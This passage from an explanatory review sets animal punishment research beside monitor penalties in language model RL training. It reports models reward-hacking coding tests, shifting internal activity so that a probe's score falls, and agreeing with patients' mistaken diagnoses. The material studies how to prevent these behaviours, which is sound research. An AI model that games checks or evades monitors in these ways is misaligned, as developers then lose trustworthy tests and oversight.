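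An experiment by Neal Miller in 1960 fits both explanations. Miller trained rats to run down an alley to food, then gave some of them increasingly strong shocks in the goal box while the others kept running without shock. When the others later received shocks there too, they slowed down much more than the rats whose shocks had increased gradually. The gradually shocked rats had become used to shock and had also learned to approach food in spite of it.

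Kurtz and Walters (1962) gave one group of rats inescapable shocks before any training with food, and only confined another group. Both groups then learned equally well to run to food. When they added shock in the goal box, the previously shocked rats slowed down more, the opposite of Miller's result. If repetition alone weakened the effect of shock, these rats should have slowed down less.

Cappell and Rodin (1969) looked for the reason in *Fear-increasing effects of experience with shock*. They gave 30 rats twenty inescapable shocks a day for four days and confined another 30 without shocking them. Half of each group then spent five minutes in a large, brightly lit arena without shock. The shocks had made the rats more fearful, and they stayed in the same place for about 30 of the observation intervals, compared with about 19 for the unshocked rats. The other half of each group took an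 escape test, in which the shocked rats were slower than the unshocked rats on the first trial but improved more steadily.

Rats can also learn persistence directly from a mixture of reward and punishment. Linden (1976), in *The effect of intensity and frequency of intermittent punishment in acquisition*, trained rats to approach a goal for food and shocked some of them on two, three or four of the six trials each day. After the food stopped, these rats kept approaching for longer than rats that had never been shocked. Linden attributed this to counterconditioning.

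Earlier shock can reduce fear as well as increase it, perhaps depending on its strength, its timing and where it happened. Two master's theses from McMaster University studied the effects of earlier shock. Goldberg (1961) started from observations that animals with experience of shock later react to it much less, and asked how far this depends on the shocks occurring in similar surroundings. In Brimer (1961), rats that had already had unsignaled shocks were later given a signal followed by shock. For several days they pressed faster during the signal, whereas inexperienced rats usually press less.

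An experiment that separates the explanations would need several groups of rats, all trained to run to the same food and all tested with the same strong shock in the goal box. They would differ in what happened before the test:

| Before the test | If habituation is the cause | If counterconditioning is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rising shocks in the goal box, followed by food | tolerant | tolerant |
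| The same shocks in another box, without food | tolerant | not tolerant |
| Constant mild shocks in the goal box, followed by food, then a sudden jump | partly tolerant | partly tolerant |
| No shocks | not tolerant | not tolerant |

The advice depends on how the third group responds to the strong shock. If these rats tolerate it as well as those that reached it in small steps, previous exposure weakens punishment, and raising the shock gradually is only one way to provide that exposure. If they stop running, the size of the last step matters, as behavioral inertia implies. Kurtz and Walters' results count against habituation as a complete explanation, as do those from the monkeys and the cocaine rats, in which strong shocks made weaker ones more effective. Habituation may still contribute when the shocks are mild.

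### How well the advice has held up

Courses on learning still teach, with little qualification, that a punisher should not start mild and become more intense. Meier warns in course slides that stopping the behavior will then take a more intense punisher than it would have at the start. This is a fair summary of the evidence for strong shocks in pigeons and rats.

There is much less evidence about people and milder punishers, and the advice against raising punishment gradually conflicts with most clinicians' principle of trying the least intrusive procedure first. A therapist who begins with a reprimand, moves on to a short time-out and then to a longer one is following the schedule that worked worst in pigeons. But a reprimand and a time-out are different events, whereas weak and strong shocks differ only in intensity, so tolerance of a reprimand may not carry over to a time-out. The shock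 results are a reason to choose a punisher that is likely to work at once, but not to choose the most severe one available.

Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues describe raising the shock from session to session as a common design in current experiments, although Azrin and Holz advised against it. Experimenters choose it because it gives them more control over how fast responding falls, but it also produces more habituation and less suppression overall. *The Role of the Posterior Paraventricular Nucleus of the Thalamus* reports a recent heroin experiment in which rats took less of the drug as the shock grew stronger over successive days. At the start of punishment, their presses for access to the drug had gone up slightly, though not significantly.

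Whether the shock is constant or rising also affects how much animals appear to differ. The 2018 review describes work by Marchant and colleagues, who found that a constant shock split a large population of rats into a sensitive group and an insensitive one. When the shock rose during the test, the differences were smaller. Rising shocks also produce higher measurements of how much punishment rats will endure for a drug, and part of that measured tolerance may come from the gradual increase.

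### What happens to the size of a penalty

A developer who wants a stronger punisher can subtract a larger number from the reward. In GRPO this often changes nothing, because the algorithm divides each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group.

Suppose all the rollouts in a group would have earned the same reward, and the monitor flags a share k of them. Each flagged rollout loses L. The group mean falls by kL, so a flagged rollout ends up (1 − k)L below the mean. The standard deviation is L√(k(1 − k)). Dividing one by the other removes L:

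advantage of a flagged rollout = −(1 − k)L / (L√(k(1 − k))) = −√((1 − k)/k).

If the monitor flags 4 of 16 rollouts, k is 0.25, each flagged rollout has an advantage of −1.73, and each of the other twelve has +0.58. These figures are the same whether the penalty is 0.1, 3 or 1,000, but they change with the number of rollouts flagged. A single flagged rollout has an advantage of −3.87, while if 12 of the 16 are flagged, each has only −0.58.

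The size of the penalty matters when other rewards in the group differ, because the penalty then competes with them. In the earlier example, four programs are correct, eleven fail and one is a cheat, which the monitor flags. The advantages change with the penalty as follows:

| Penalty | Flagged cheat | Correct program | Failed program | Gap between correct and failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.48 | +1.48 | −0.67 | 2.16 |
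| 1.5 | +0.51 | +1.66 | −0.65 | 2.32 |
| 3 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| 6 | −2.25 | +1.54 | −0.36 | 1.90 |
| 12 | −3.41 | +1.04 | −0.07 | 1.11 |
| 30 | −3.80 | +0.57 | +0.14 | 0.44 |
| 300 | −3.87 | +0.29 | +0.25 | 0.04 |

The column for the cheat roughly resembles the curves for pigeons and monkeys. A small penalty leaves the cheat with a positive advantage, so training still makes it more common. As the penalty rises from 1.5 to 6, the advantage turns negative and falls steeply. Above about 12, it hardly changes. But this shape is purely a result of arithmetic, and the useful range of penalties depends on the other rewards. If a correct program earned 30 instead of 3, the penalties would have to be ten times as large to have the same effects.

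On problems that the model can't solve, a flagged cheat's advantage doesn't fall gradually as the penalty rises. If the other fifteen programs all fail and earn 0.5, the cheat has an advantage of +3.87 at any penalty below 3, so a penalty of 2.9 encourages it as much as no penalty does. At exactly 3, the cheat also earns 0.5, and every advantage is zero. Above 3, its advantage is −3.87.

Some versions of GRPO subtract the group mean but do not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage scales with the size of the penalty. If 4 of 16 rollouts are flagged and the rollouts' rewards are otherwise equal, each flagged rollout has an advantage of −0.75L, where L is the penalty. A penalty of 30 therefore gives an advantage ten times as large as a penalty of 3. A very large penalty can make a single update large enough to damage the model, unless the software limits the update's size.

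### A penalty that was slightly too small

In December 2025, Wong, Engels and Nanda described a run that shows what can go wrong near the threshold. They used a penalty of 3 and a simulated monitor that was 90 percent accurate. After about 50 steps, the monitor missed a few cheats, which earned the full reward of 3.5. The average cheat briefly earned more than the average rollout, so the updates made cheating more common. By about step 100, cheats made up around 20 percent of each batch of 256 rollouts.

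With that many cheats, luck no longer had much influence, and the average cheat earned the 0.8 expected with this monitor and penalty. On problems the model couldn't solve, cheating was still the better bet. Wong, Engels and Nanda calculated that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to

0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 3.5 = −0.1,

which is less than a failed program earns. They expected this to prevent the outbreak, but warned that honest programs flagged by mistake would also lose more.

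The extra point would probably matter even more after advantages are normalized than these averages suggest. In a group with one cheat, fifteen failures and no false alarms, a penalty of 3 gives a flagged cheat an advantage of zero and a missed one +3.87, for an average of about +0.4. With a penalty of 4, the average is about −3.1. A penalty of 3.1 would do equally well here. False alarms make this drop less sharp, because a failed program flagged by mistake earns even less than a flagged cheat, which raises the flagged cheat's advantage. This is a reason to set the penalty well above the threshold rather than just over it.

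### Penalties of half, equal and double size

In the 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues set the penalty to half, one and two times the reward for passing the tests, or 1.5, 3 and 6 in the programming task. They also varied how readily the monitor flagged a rollout, and compared a fixed penalty for every flagged rollout with a "progressive" one that grows with the monitor's score.

To put all these settings on one scale, they measured the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, which they called monitor reward dominance. The model almost never cheats that early, so the measure mostly reflects how much the monitor penalizes honest programs.

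Runs in which the monitor dominated more ended in reward hacking less often, with a correlation of −0.65. Small penalties did not reduce cheating at all, because cheating still earned more reward than honest attempts. A half-size penalty could hardly have reduced it, because a cheat would have earned 2.0 on average even if a perfect monitor had caught every one, compared with 1.55 for an honest attempt when the model solves 35 percent of problems.

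A larger penalty also leaves more room for a monitor to get worse during training. At the same success rate, the share of cheats caught must exceed the share of honest attempts flagged by 65 percentage points with a penalty of 3, but by only about 33 points with a penalty of 6. The language model judge that flagged 3.5 percent of honest answers and missed about a third of the cheats falls just short of the first margin and is well above the second. These figures compare only average rewards. Under GRPO, doubling a penalty that is already large less than doubles the push, as the table of advantages shows.

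When the monitor was a probe, training tended to shift the model's internal activity more if the penalty was strong enough to dominate the reward, though the correlation was weak (−0.24). Wong and colleagues measured this shift by having the probe score the same text twice, once from the trained model's activity and once from the original model's. A lower score from the trained model means that training has changed its internal activity in a way that makes the text look less suspicious to the probe.

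The progressive penalty at double size did the most damage. In 40 percent of those runs, the model ended up giving almost only incorrect answers while its internal activity shifted to lower the probe's score. GRPO's normalization of rewards within each group probably contributed. Suppose sixteen programs all fail, and the probe gives eight of them a score of 0.10 and the other eight 0.12. If a fixed penalty applies only above a threshold higher than these scores, all sixteen get the same reward and the group doesn't affect training. With a progressive penalty of 6 times the score, the rewards differ by 0.12, and GRPO turns this into advantages of +1 and −1. On every problem the model can't solve, it then learns only to lower the probe's score.

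### The cost of a very large penalty

Even with perfect normalization and a perfect monitor, an enormous penalty makes the model learn to program more slowly, although no advantage can fall below −3.87. The speed of learning depends on the gap between the advantages of correct and failed programs, shown in the last column of the table of advantages. The gap is 2.31 with a penalty of 3 but only 0.44 with a penalty of 30. With a penalty of 300, a failed program has nearly the same positive advantage as a correct one, so the model learns little from the update except to avoid the cheat.

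A huge penalty for one program in a group of sixteen makes the differences among the other fifteen negligible by comparison. If the monitor flags only cheats, this happens only in groups that contain a cheat. False alarms make it happen in other groups too. If the monitor flags 5 percent of honest attempts, about 56 percent of groups of sixteen honest attempts will contain at least one false alarm. If it flags 1 percent, about 15 percent will.

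The learning signal lost to a false alarm grows quickly with the penalty. In a group of four correct programs and twelve failures, with no cheats, the gap in advantage between correct and failed programs is 2.31 when there are no false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags one of the failures, the gap between the correct programs and the other eleven failures falls to 1.90 with a penalty of 3, to 1.44 with a penalty of 6 and to 0.40 with a penalty of 30. Azrin and Holz's advice to make the punisher as intense as possible therefore does not carry over to GRPO. Once flagged cheats score clearly below failed programs, a larger penalty mainly slows the rest of the model's learning.

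### Raising the penalty during training

Wong and colleagues kept the penalty constant throughout each run, so their results do not show whether a penalty works better if it starts at full size than if it is raised gradually. Some developers already use constrained reinforcement learning, in which the software raises a penalty while violations exceed a set limit and lowers it when they fall below that limit. If the penalty starts near zero, it is introduced gradually, but the purpose is to find the right size, not to compare schedules.

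Neither explanation of tolerance in animals has an obvious counterpart in language model training. The model does not receive the penalty as input, so it can't get used to the penalty or learn that the penalty signals a reward. A penalty of 3 at step 300 has the same effect on a given group of rollouts as it would have had at step 1, whatever penalties came before.

The arithmetic still suggests starting with a strong penalty, though this is an inference, not an experimental result. Until a rising penalty passes the break-even level, it doesn't act as a punisher at all, because training continues to make cheating more common. By the time it reaches that level, the level may have changed. With the 90 percent accurate monitor, the break-even penalty is 3.0 when the model solves 20 percent of problems, and it falls to about 2.4 as the model improves to 35 percent. A penalty of 3.2 from the first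 step would stay above break-even throughout and prevent cheating. But if the penalty rises slowly to 3.2, and the model meanwhile cheats so much that its honest attempts succeed only 5 percent of the time, the break-even penalty is about 3.6, so a penalty of 3.2 fails to stop the cheating.

The model's current behavior, stored in its weights, carries over from one penalty to the next, which resembles the monkeys' behavioral inertia more than habituation. A model that rarely cheats produces few cheats for training to reward, just as an animal that has nearly stopped pressing has few chances to find out that the shock has weakened.

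Making cheating rare is not much protection by itself, though, since Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the loophole from a starting rate of only 0.09 percent. To prevent this, a strong early penalty would have to make cheating much rarer. At 0.001 percent, batches of 256 would contain an attempt about once every 390 steps, or roughly once per run.

Starting with a strong penalty also has a drawback in model training that it does not have with pigeons, where every peck is the behavior being punished. Early in training, when only 0.09 percent of attempts are cheats, a monitor that catches 90 percent of cheats and flags 5 percent of honest attempts would flag about 8 cheats and 500 honest attempts in every 10,000. About 98 percent of the penalties would fall on honest work, at the time when the model has the most to learn from it.

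Whether preventing cheating justifies the harm to the model's programming depends on how soon cheating breaks out and how often the monitor is wrong. A test would need to compare at least three schedules that end at the same penalty: one that starts at full size, one that reaches full size before the usual outbreak at 80 to 100 steps, and one that reaches it afterwards. If the penalty only has to pass a threshold before cheating breaks out, the first two should prevent cheating about equally well, and the second should do less harm to the model's programming. Pigeons would still have built up tolerance to a gradually raised punisher, even if it reached full strength before any outbreak.

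## What else the learner can do to earn reward

In most of the experiments described so far, the animal had only one way to earn food, so it could avoid shocks only by working less and risking the loss of some food. Azrin and Holz recommended also giving the learner an unpunished response that earns the same reward or more. Azrin had helped test this idea in two studies of psychiatric patients.

### A second lever

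Herman and Azrin (1964) gave male patients cigarettes for pressing a lever on a variable-interval schedule, then punished the presses with a loud noise. The noise moderately reduced pressing when the men had only that lever, but they stopped pressing it altogether when a second lever earned cigarettes without the noise. Similarly, Holz, Azrin and Ayllon (1963) had found that a time-out had little effect when patients had only one response available, but eliminated that response once they could earn the reward in another way.

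With a second lever available, the men would have pressed the first less often even without the noise. But on variable-interval schedules, trying both levers usually earns more reward than staying on one, so the second lever alone would not explain why the men abandoned one of them.

The alternative can earn a different reward. In *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, Pelloux, Murray and Everitt (2014) let rats work for cocaine. To get it, a rat pressed a "seeking" lever until a random interval averaging two minutes had passed, then pressed a "taking" lever once. Some of the rats could also poke their noses into a tray for drops of sugar solution, which was never punished. Over eight sessions, half of the attempts to get cocaine ended in a half-second shock instead. Some rats were shocked for pressing the seeking lever, others for pressing the taking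 lever.

When no sugar was available, shocking rats for taking cocaine reduced their use less than shocking them for seeking it, but with sugar available the two punishments were about equally effective. The rats also poked for sugar more often once punishment began, especially those shocked for taking. In the last three sessions, rats shocked for taking hesitated longer at the taking lever when sugar was available than when it wasn't. A shocked attempt brought no cocaine, so the experiment combined punishment with some extinction. This was true both with and without sugar, so the comparison between those conditions still holds.

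In a second experiment, Pelloux and colleagues first gave rats access to cocaine for one or six hours a day for about two weeks. In the rats given six hours a day, punishment suppressed cocaine seeking more when sugar was also available, but some kept seeking cocaine despite the shocks and the sugar.

Thompson and colleagues (1999) tried the same combination with four adults with intellectual disabilities who hit or bit themselves. According to *Effects of reinforcement for alternative behavior during punishment of self-injury*, Behaviorist Book Club's summary for clinicians, the therapists responded to each instance with a brief reprimand or light manual restraint. They also gave the adults leisure items and praised them for handling the items. The mild punishment worked better with this reinforcement than without it. So leisure items and praise can help even when therapists don't know what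 reinforces the self-injury.

### How well the punished response pays

Azrin and Holz also recommended making the learner want the reward less and rewarding the punished response less often. Their work with Hake gives some support to the first recommendation, since hungrier pigeons pecked more despite the shocks. Pelloux and colleagues also found that the same shocks suppressed responding much more in rats trained to work only for sugar than in rats that worked for cocaine.

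The cocaine rats had to wait ten minutes between attempts and the sugar rats only 20 seconds, and cocaine may itself change how a rat reacts to shock. We therefore can't conclude that the rats simply wanted cocaine more. A better test would use one reward and vary only how recently the rats had received it.

The results of Beecroft and colleagues' experiment with food pellets agree with Azrin and Holz on the second recommendation, although the groups were small. Shocking rats for every sixteenth press reduced pressing by 56 percent when every press earned food and by 81 percent when every fourth did, compared with unshocked rats on the same food schedule. The shocked rats made more presses when food was rarer, but rats on that schedule also pressed far more without shocks.

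The rule for earning the reward also matters, even when the amount earned is similar. *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats* (Jones, Spencer and colleagues, 2024) compared two rules for the seeking lever in 120 rats working for cocaine and 55 working for food. Under the ratio rule, each press had a one-in-twenty chance of giving access to the taking lever. Under the interval rule, the first press after a random wait averaging 60 seconds gave access. On a third of the trials, earning access also brought a shock, but the reward remained available.

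Over four days of punishment, rats working for cocaine completed a larger share of their usual trials under the interval rule than under the ratio rule. Among rats working for food, females showed the same difference, while males resisted punishment under both rules.

The shocks reduced presses more than completed trials under the interval rule, where rats lose few rewards by pressing more slowly, but reduced both equally under the ratio rule. Jones and colleagues concluded that this difference between the rules explains the gap between presses and rewards, but not why the rats on the interval rule resisted punishment more. They suspected habit, because interval schedules tend to produce responses that an animal repeats regardless of the outcome.

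### Does punishment subtract value or add it elsewhere?

Psychologists have explained the effect of an alternative response in two ways. Punishment might subtract from the value of the punished response, so that the animal does something else instead. Or it might strengthen the other responses, because they avoid the shock. Both explanations predict that a rat will move from a punished lever to a safe one, so distinguishing between them requires quantitative tests.

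The usual starting point is Herrnstein's matching law. It states that an animal choosing between two responses divides its behavior in the same proportion as the rewards it gets from them:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂),

where B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of responses and F₁ and F₂ are the numbers of rewards. A pigeon that gets 40 portions of grain an hour from the left key and 20 from the right should make two thirds of its pecks on the left. Animals often deviate from this rule in systematic ways, and *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* describes a generalized version that fits their behavior better.

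In the subtractive model, which Farley and Fantino proposed in 1978, each punisher cancels a certain amount of reward. If P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of punishers and c is the number of rewards that one punisher cancels, then

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = (F₁ − cP₁) / [(F₁ − cP₁) + (F₂ − cP₂)].

In the additive model, which Deluty proposed in 1976, a punisher for one response counts as extra reward for the other:

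B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = (F₁ + cP₂) / [(F₁ + cP₂) + (F₂ + cP₁)].

Suppose that one shock cancels one portion of grain, so c is 1. The models then predict these shares of pecks on the left key:

| Grain per hour (left, right) | Shocks per hour (left, right) | Subtractive model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 20 | 0, 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 40, 20 | 10, 0 | 60% | 57% |
| 40, 20 | 10, 10 | 75% | 63% |
| 80, 40 | 10, 10 | 70% | 64% |

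When only one key brings shocks, the models' predictions are too similar to tell the models apart. The predictions diverge when both keys bring the same number of shocks. In the subtractive model, ten shocks take away a quarter of the left key's value and half of the right key's, so the pigeon should prefer the left key more strongly than before. In the additive model, both keys gain the same amount, so the preference should weaken.

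Three choice experiments with pigeons, published in 1980, tested these predictions. Adding equal punishment to both keys strengthened the birds' preference for the richer one. Increasing the food on both keys by the same factor, with punishment unchanged, weakened the preference, as it does from the third row of the table to the fourth. Both results favor the subtractive model, since the additive model predicts the opposite of each.

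Researchers have continued to revise quantitative models of punishment. *Predicting and Testing a Contemporary Quantitative Model of Punishment* (Klapes, 2020) developed five new models from the generalized matching law. In 2025, Fontes and colleagues tested the subtractive model on pigeons choosing between two keys that delivered food on changing schedules. According to Behaviorist Book Club's summary, *Punishment and dynamic choice*, the pigeons shifted toward the richer or safer key but did not completely stop making the punished response.

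The subtractive model also partly explains the effect of the second lever. Suppose a lever earns 40 rewards an hour, and everything else a patient might do, including resting, is worth 10 in total. The model then gives the lever 40/50, or 80 percent, of the patient's behavior. Punishment that cancels 20 rewards lowers this to 20/30, or 67 percent, a reduction of about a sixth. If a second lever also earns 40 rewards, the same punishment lowers the first lever's share from 40/90 to 20/70, a reduction of more than a third. So the same punisher suppresses the response about twice as much. But the model still predicts a good deal of pressing on the punished lever, whereas Herman and Azrin's patients stopped pressing it completely.

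### What the animals did instead

The choice experiments count against one mathematical version of the idea that punishment strengthens other behavior. Older versions described a mechanism. In one, the lever comes to trigger the animal's immediate reaction to shock, such as crouching, which interferes with pressing. In another, which Dinsmoor proposed in the 1950s, the sensations of starting to press come to signal shock and become unpleasant. Anything that interrupts the press ends these sensations, and the relief reinforces the interruption.

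Dunham objected that psychologists had assumed this other behavior occurred but seldom measured it. When a rat stopped pressing, they took this as evidence that it had learned to do something else. Theories like Dinsmoor's were especially hard to test because the important events took place inside the animal and an increase in almost any other behavior counted as support for them.

Dunham addressed this by measuring several behaviors at once. An early experiment used two rats that pressed a lever for food and, as rats on such schedules often do, drank very large amounts of water between pellets. When one rat received a mild shock for pressing, it pressed less and, after some initial disruption, drank even more than before. When the other rat received a shock for drinking, it drank less and pressed more.

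Recording only two behaviors could not rule out that the shocks had made the rats more active in general. Dunham's laboratory therefore studied nine gerbils that had food, water and a strip of paper to shred. Before punishment, eating, drinking and shredding filled about 25 minutes of each half-hour session, with shredding taking the most time and drinking the least. Three gerbils then got shocks for eating, three for shredding and three for drinking. The shock came as soon as the gerbil began the activity and again every two seconds until it stopped.

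The shocks also caused a new behavior, biting the bars of the floor. In every gerbil, the punished activity fell and exactly one other activity rose above its earlier level:

| Punished activity | Activity that increased |
|---|---|
| Eating | Shredding, in all three gerbils |
| Shredding | Biting the bars, in all three gerbils |
| Drinking | Shredding in two gerbils, biting the bars in one |

Only one activity increased, which is evidence against general arousal. In several gerbils, bar biting faded while the punished activity stayed low. This counts against the theory that an animal's reaction to shock keeps it from responding.

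An alternative did develop, as the avoidance theories predict, but too late to explain the suppression. The punished activity fell quickly, while the activity that eventually replaced it was disrupted at first and then rose slowly. A defender of the avoidance theory could reply that biting the bars blocked eating at first and shredding blocked it later. But if any sequence of behaviors can count as the alternative, the theory no longer rules anything out. Dunham proposed instead that animals inhibit responses that predict shock and separately increase responses that predict its absence.

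The experiment was small, and the observers recorded biting in the first punishment session for only five of the nine gerbils. Even so, the result shows that the alternative is hard to guess in advance. Gerbils punished for shredding turned to biting, which they had not been doing before the shocks, rather than to eating, their second most common activity.

### Where a language model's probability goes

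If a gerbil spends less of a thirty-minute session shredding paper, it must spend more of it on something else, even if that is inactivity. A language model's output probabilities likewise add up to 1, so when a penalty makes one output less likely, others must become more likely. The developer can calculate which ones.

Dunham illustrated the method with an imaginary gerbil that spends 0.6 of its time shredding, 0.3 eating and 0.1 drinking. Suppose a model has three possible outputs, A, B and C, with the same probabilities. The model computes these from a score for each output, and a higher score means a higher probability. If training penalizes output A with one update of step size 1, the scores change as follows:

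- The score of A falls by 1 minus its probability, or 0.4.
- The score of every other output rises by that output's own probability, so B gains 0.3 and C gains 0.1.

To get the new probabilities, the software multiplies each old probability by e raised to the change in score, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

| Output | Before | After one update | After two | After three | After four |
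|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (penalized) | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

After the first update, B has gained 0.14 and C only 0.02. B gains more only because it was already more likely, since the update contains no information about the quality of B or C. The penalty on A has worked well if B is a correct answer, but if B is another way of cheating that the monitor misses, the penalty has mostly produced more of B.

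After repeated penalties on A, C ends up less likely than at the start, although C itself was never penalized. This happens more slowly in practice than in the table, where every update penalizes A. In practice the model gets a penalty only when it writes A, which it does less and less often. Zhu and colleagues use a version of the update that is weaker when the penalized output is less likely. It gives about 0.50, 0.38 and 0.11 after the first step, a smaller change in the same direction. Real outputs also share words and weights, so a penalty on one can spread to similar ones.

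In GRPO, the advantages in a group sum to zero, so lowering one rollout's advantage raises those of others. The penalty therefore also reinforces an alternative, which is similar to providing the second lever. Because a penalty for some rollouts is equivalent to a bonus for the rest, the two explanations that the pigeon experiments compared can't be separated in GRPO.

GRPO reinforces whatever alternatives scored better in the same group. If one program cheats, the other fifteen fail, and the monitor's penalty is more than 3, the cheat gets an advantage of −3.87 and each failure gets +0.26. The update then makes the fifteen wrong programs more likely.

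### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues found that training with penalties alone can work very well, even though a penalty contains no information about what to do instead. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, on 7,500 problems and had it answer each one eight times. One version of the training used only the correct answers and made them more likely, while another used only the wrong answers and made them less likely.

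They then tested the models on new problems from MATH, the same collection, and on AIME 2025, a much harder competition. They measured the percentage of problems that a model solved in a single attempt and the percentage that it solved at least once in 256 attempts:

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
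| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

On MATH, penalties alone produced almost all of the improvement that GRPO did. They also preserved the model's ability to find a solution given many attempts, which training on correct answers alone damaged. Rewarding a correct answer takes probability from every other answer, including correct ones reached in a different way. The AIME results for 256 attempts are less certain, because the competition has only 30 problems and penalties alone differed from no training by only two.

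A second model, Qwen3-4B, scored 94.0 percent on MATH in a single attempt when trained with penalties alone, compared with 93.9 percent when trained with GRPO. Training on correct answers alone did not improve this model. Zhu and colleagues got the best overall results with Qwen2.5-Math-7B by training on both correct and incorrect answers but giving correct ones a tenth of the usual weight.

Two features of the update limit the damage it does. It barely lowers the probability of a token that the model was almost certain to write, so the model mostly keeps using the ordinary words and grammar that appear in a wrong answer. The penalties for a mistake also end once the model no longer makes it.

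The method also depends on what the model would otherwise write. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved 63 percent of the MATH problems in one attempt and nearly all of them within 256 attempts. When it gave a wrong answer, a correct one was often among the likelier alternatives, as in the example if B were correct. Zhu and colleagues recommend their method for models that start out strong. Their results don't show that penalties can teach a model to do something it almost never does.

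Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, also found that wrong answers can be very informative, although they did not use penalties. They trained one copy of a model on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers. To answer a multiple-choice question, they subtracted the second copy's score for each option from the first copy's. The original model chose correctly 60 percent of the time, the copy trained on correct answers 66 percent, and the combination 81 percent. Increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 raised accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points.

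The combination did about as well when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the first copy with the untrained model, so most of the benefit came from the wrong answers. A few hundred wrong answers can't contain much science, and they concluded that the model already had the knowledge but gave too much probability to plausible mistakes. Training against those mistakes could easily improve results on this test, because the candidates were fixed in advance and one was always correct. A model that writes freely can shift its probability to answers that nobody has listed.

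Plausible mistakes were also the most useful. Wrong options from the same question helped more than answers to other questions, which helped more than text from an unrelated test. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers. They paired these with correct solutions and used DPO to train other models to prefer the correct ones. This raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model, already trained with reinforcement learning, by about two points across seven tests. Ordinary wrong answers did not improve all three models they tested.

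This may be because of how the update redistributes probability. Penalizing an output with a probability of 0.01 frees at most 0.01 for other outputs, so it hardly helps the correct answer. A convincing mistake may take up much of the probability that could go to the correct answer, so penalizing it can help more.

### When penalties make good answers rarer

Convincing mistakes are also the ones most likely to share text with correct answers. Deng, Ren and colleagues found that correct answers lost probability because they contained some of the penalized text. This differs from the example, where output C lost probability because B was more popular.

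In both cases, a developer who looks only at the penalized behavior can miss the damage. In the table, A falls from 0.60 to 0.01, which looks like a complete success, but C also falls by nearly half. When Wong and colleagues used the largest progressive penalty, many of the models ended up giving almost only incorrect answers, so a low rate of cheating would also have been a poor measure of success. As in Dunham's experiment, the developer also has to measure what the learner does instead.

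### Easier problems

Wong and colleagues changed the value of the alternative directly, by making honest work more likely to succeed. They replaced some of the hard programming problems with easier ones to create two more training sets of the same size. In the break-even formula, this raises q, the share of honest attempts that succeed, and so lowers the penalty needed to make cheating earn less:

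| Training problems | Solved at the start | Average reward for trying, no monitor | Break-even penalty, 90% accurate monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| Medium | 38% | 1.64 | 2.3 |
| Easy | 49% | 1.97 | 1.9 |

Models trained on easier problems cheated less often, with and without a monitor. Without a monitor, all ten runs on hard problems ended in reward hacking, compared with six of ten on easy problems, a difference that could partly be luck. Cheating also began about 70 steps later on the easy problems, which is better evidence because that difference is statistically clear.

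The average rewards do not fully explain the runs that stayed honest. Without a monitor, a successful cheat earns 3.5, well above the 1.97 for trying, so cheating should eventually take over even on the easy problems. Wong and colleagues saw only minor differences when they extended the runs on easy problems from 400 steps to 800, so the length of training probably does not explain why those runs stayed honest.

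Part of the answer may be that GRPO compares rollouts within a group. Without a monitor, the advantage of a single cheat in a group of sixteen depends on how many of the other programs are correct:

- If none of them are correct, the cheat has an advantage of +3.87.
- If three are correct, about the starting rate on hard problems, it has +1.73.
- If eight are correct, about the starting rate on easy problems, it has +0.88.
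- If all fifteen are correct, it has zero.

Correct programs get the same advantage as the cheat, so in a group with eight correct programs and one cheat, the update reinforces eight honest solutions along with the cheat. As the model improves, it solves more of the problems on every attempt, and cheating on those problems brings no advantage. Wong and colleagues similarly suggest that answering correctly more often steers the model away from cheating.

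Training on easier problems did not make the models worse at hard ones. Even among runs that ended in reward hacking, models trained on the easy set solved about 4 percentage points more of the same test problems than models trained on the hard set. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend using easier problems, or starting with easy ones and making them harder later. The second option seems attractive because the model would be better at solving the hard problems by the time it reached them, but they did not test it separately.

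Wong and colleagues tested easier problems in two other tasks, along with lower monitor thresholds and other changes. In one task, the model answered medical questions and could earn part of the reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. Together, the changes reduced this agreement to the level of models trained without the loophole, and easier questions contributed. In the other task, the model wrote biographies with a probe as the monitor, and easier subjects made the result slightly worse. They do not explain why, but an easier subject may not make honesty a better way to earn reward if every invented fact still raises the score.

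### Making the cheat pay less often

A developer can also follow Azrin and Holz's advice to reward the punished response less often. Suppose the software runs a second, protected set of tests on a random half of the programs, so that a cheat gets the reward for passing only half the time. If s is the share of cheats that get this reward, the break-even condition becomes

L > r(s − q) / (d − f).

With the 90 percent accurate monitor and a model that solves 35 percent of the problems, reducing s from 1 to 0.5 lowers the break-even penalty from about 2.4 to about 0.6. If s is smaller than q, cheating earns less than honest work even without a penalty. This fits the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, in which a flaw in the checker ruined training when exploiting it always worked but not when it worked half the time.

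A large meal makes grain less desirable to a pigeon, but language model training has no counterpart to this. A model that has earned a thousand rewards responds to the next one as it did before, except for the changes that earlier updates made to its weights. The developer can reduce the reward for passing the tests, but this also reduces the reward for honest solutions.

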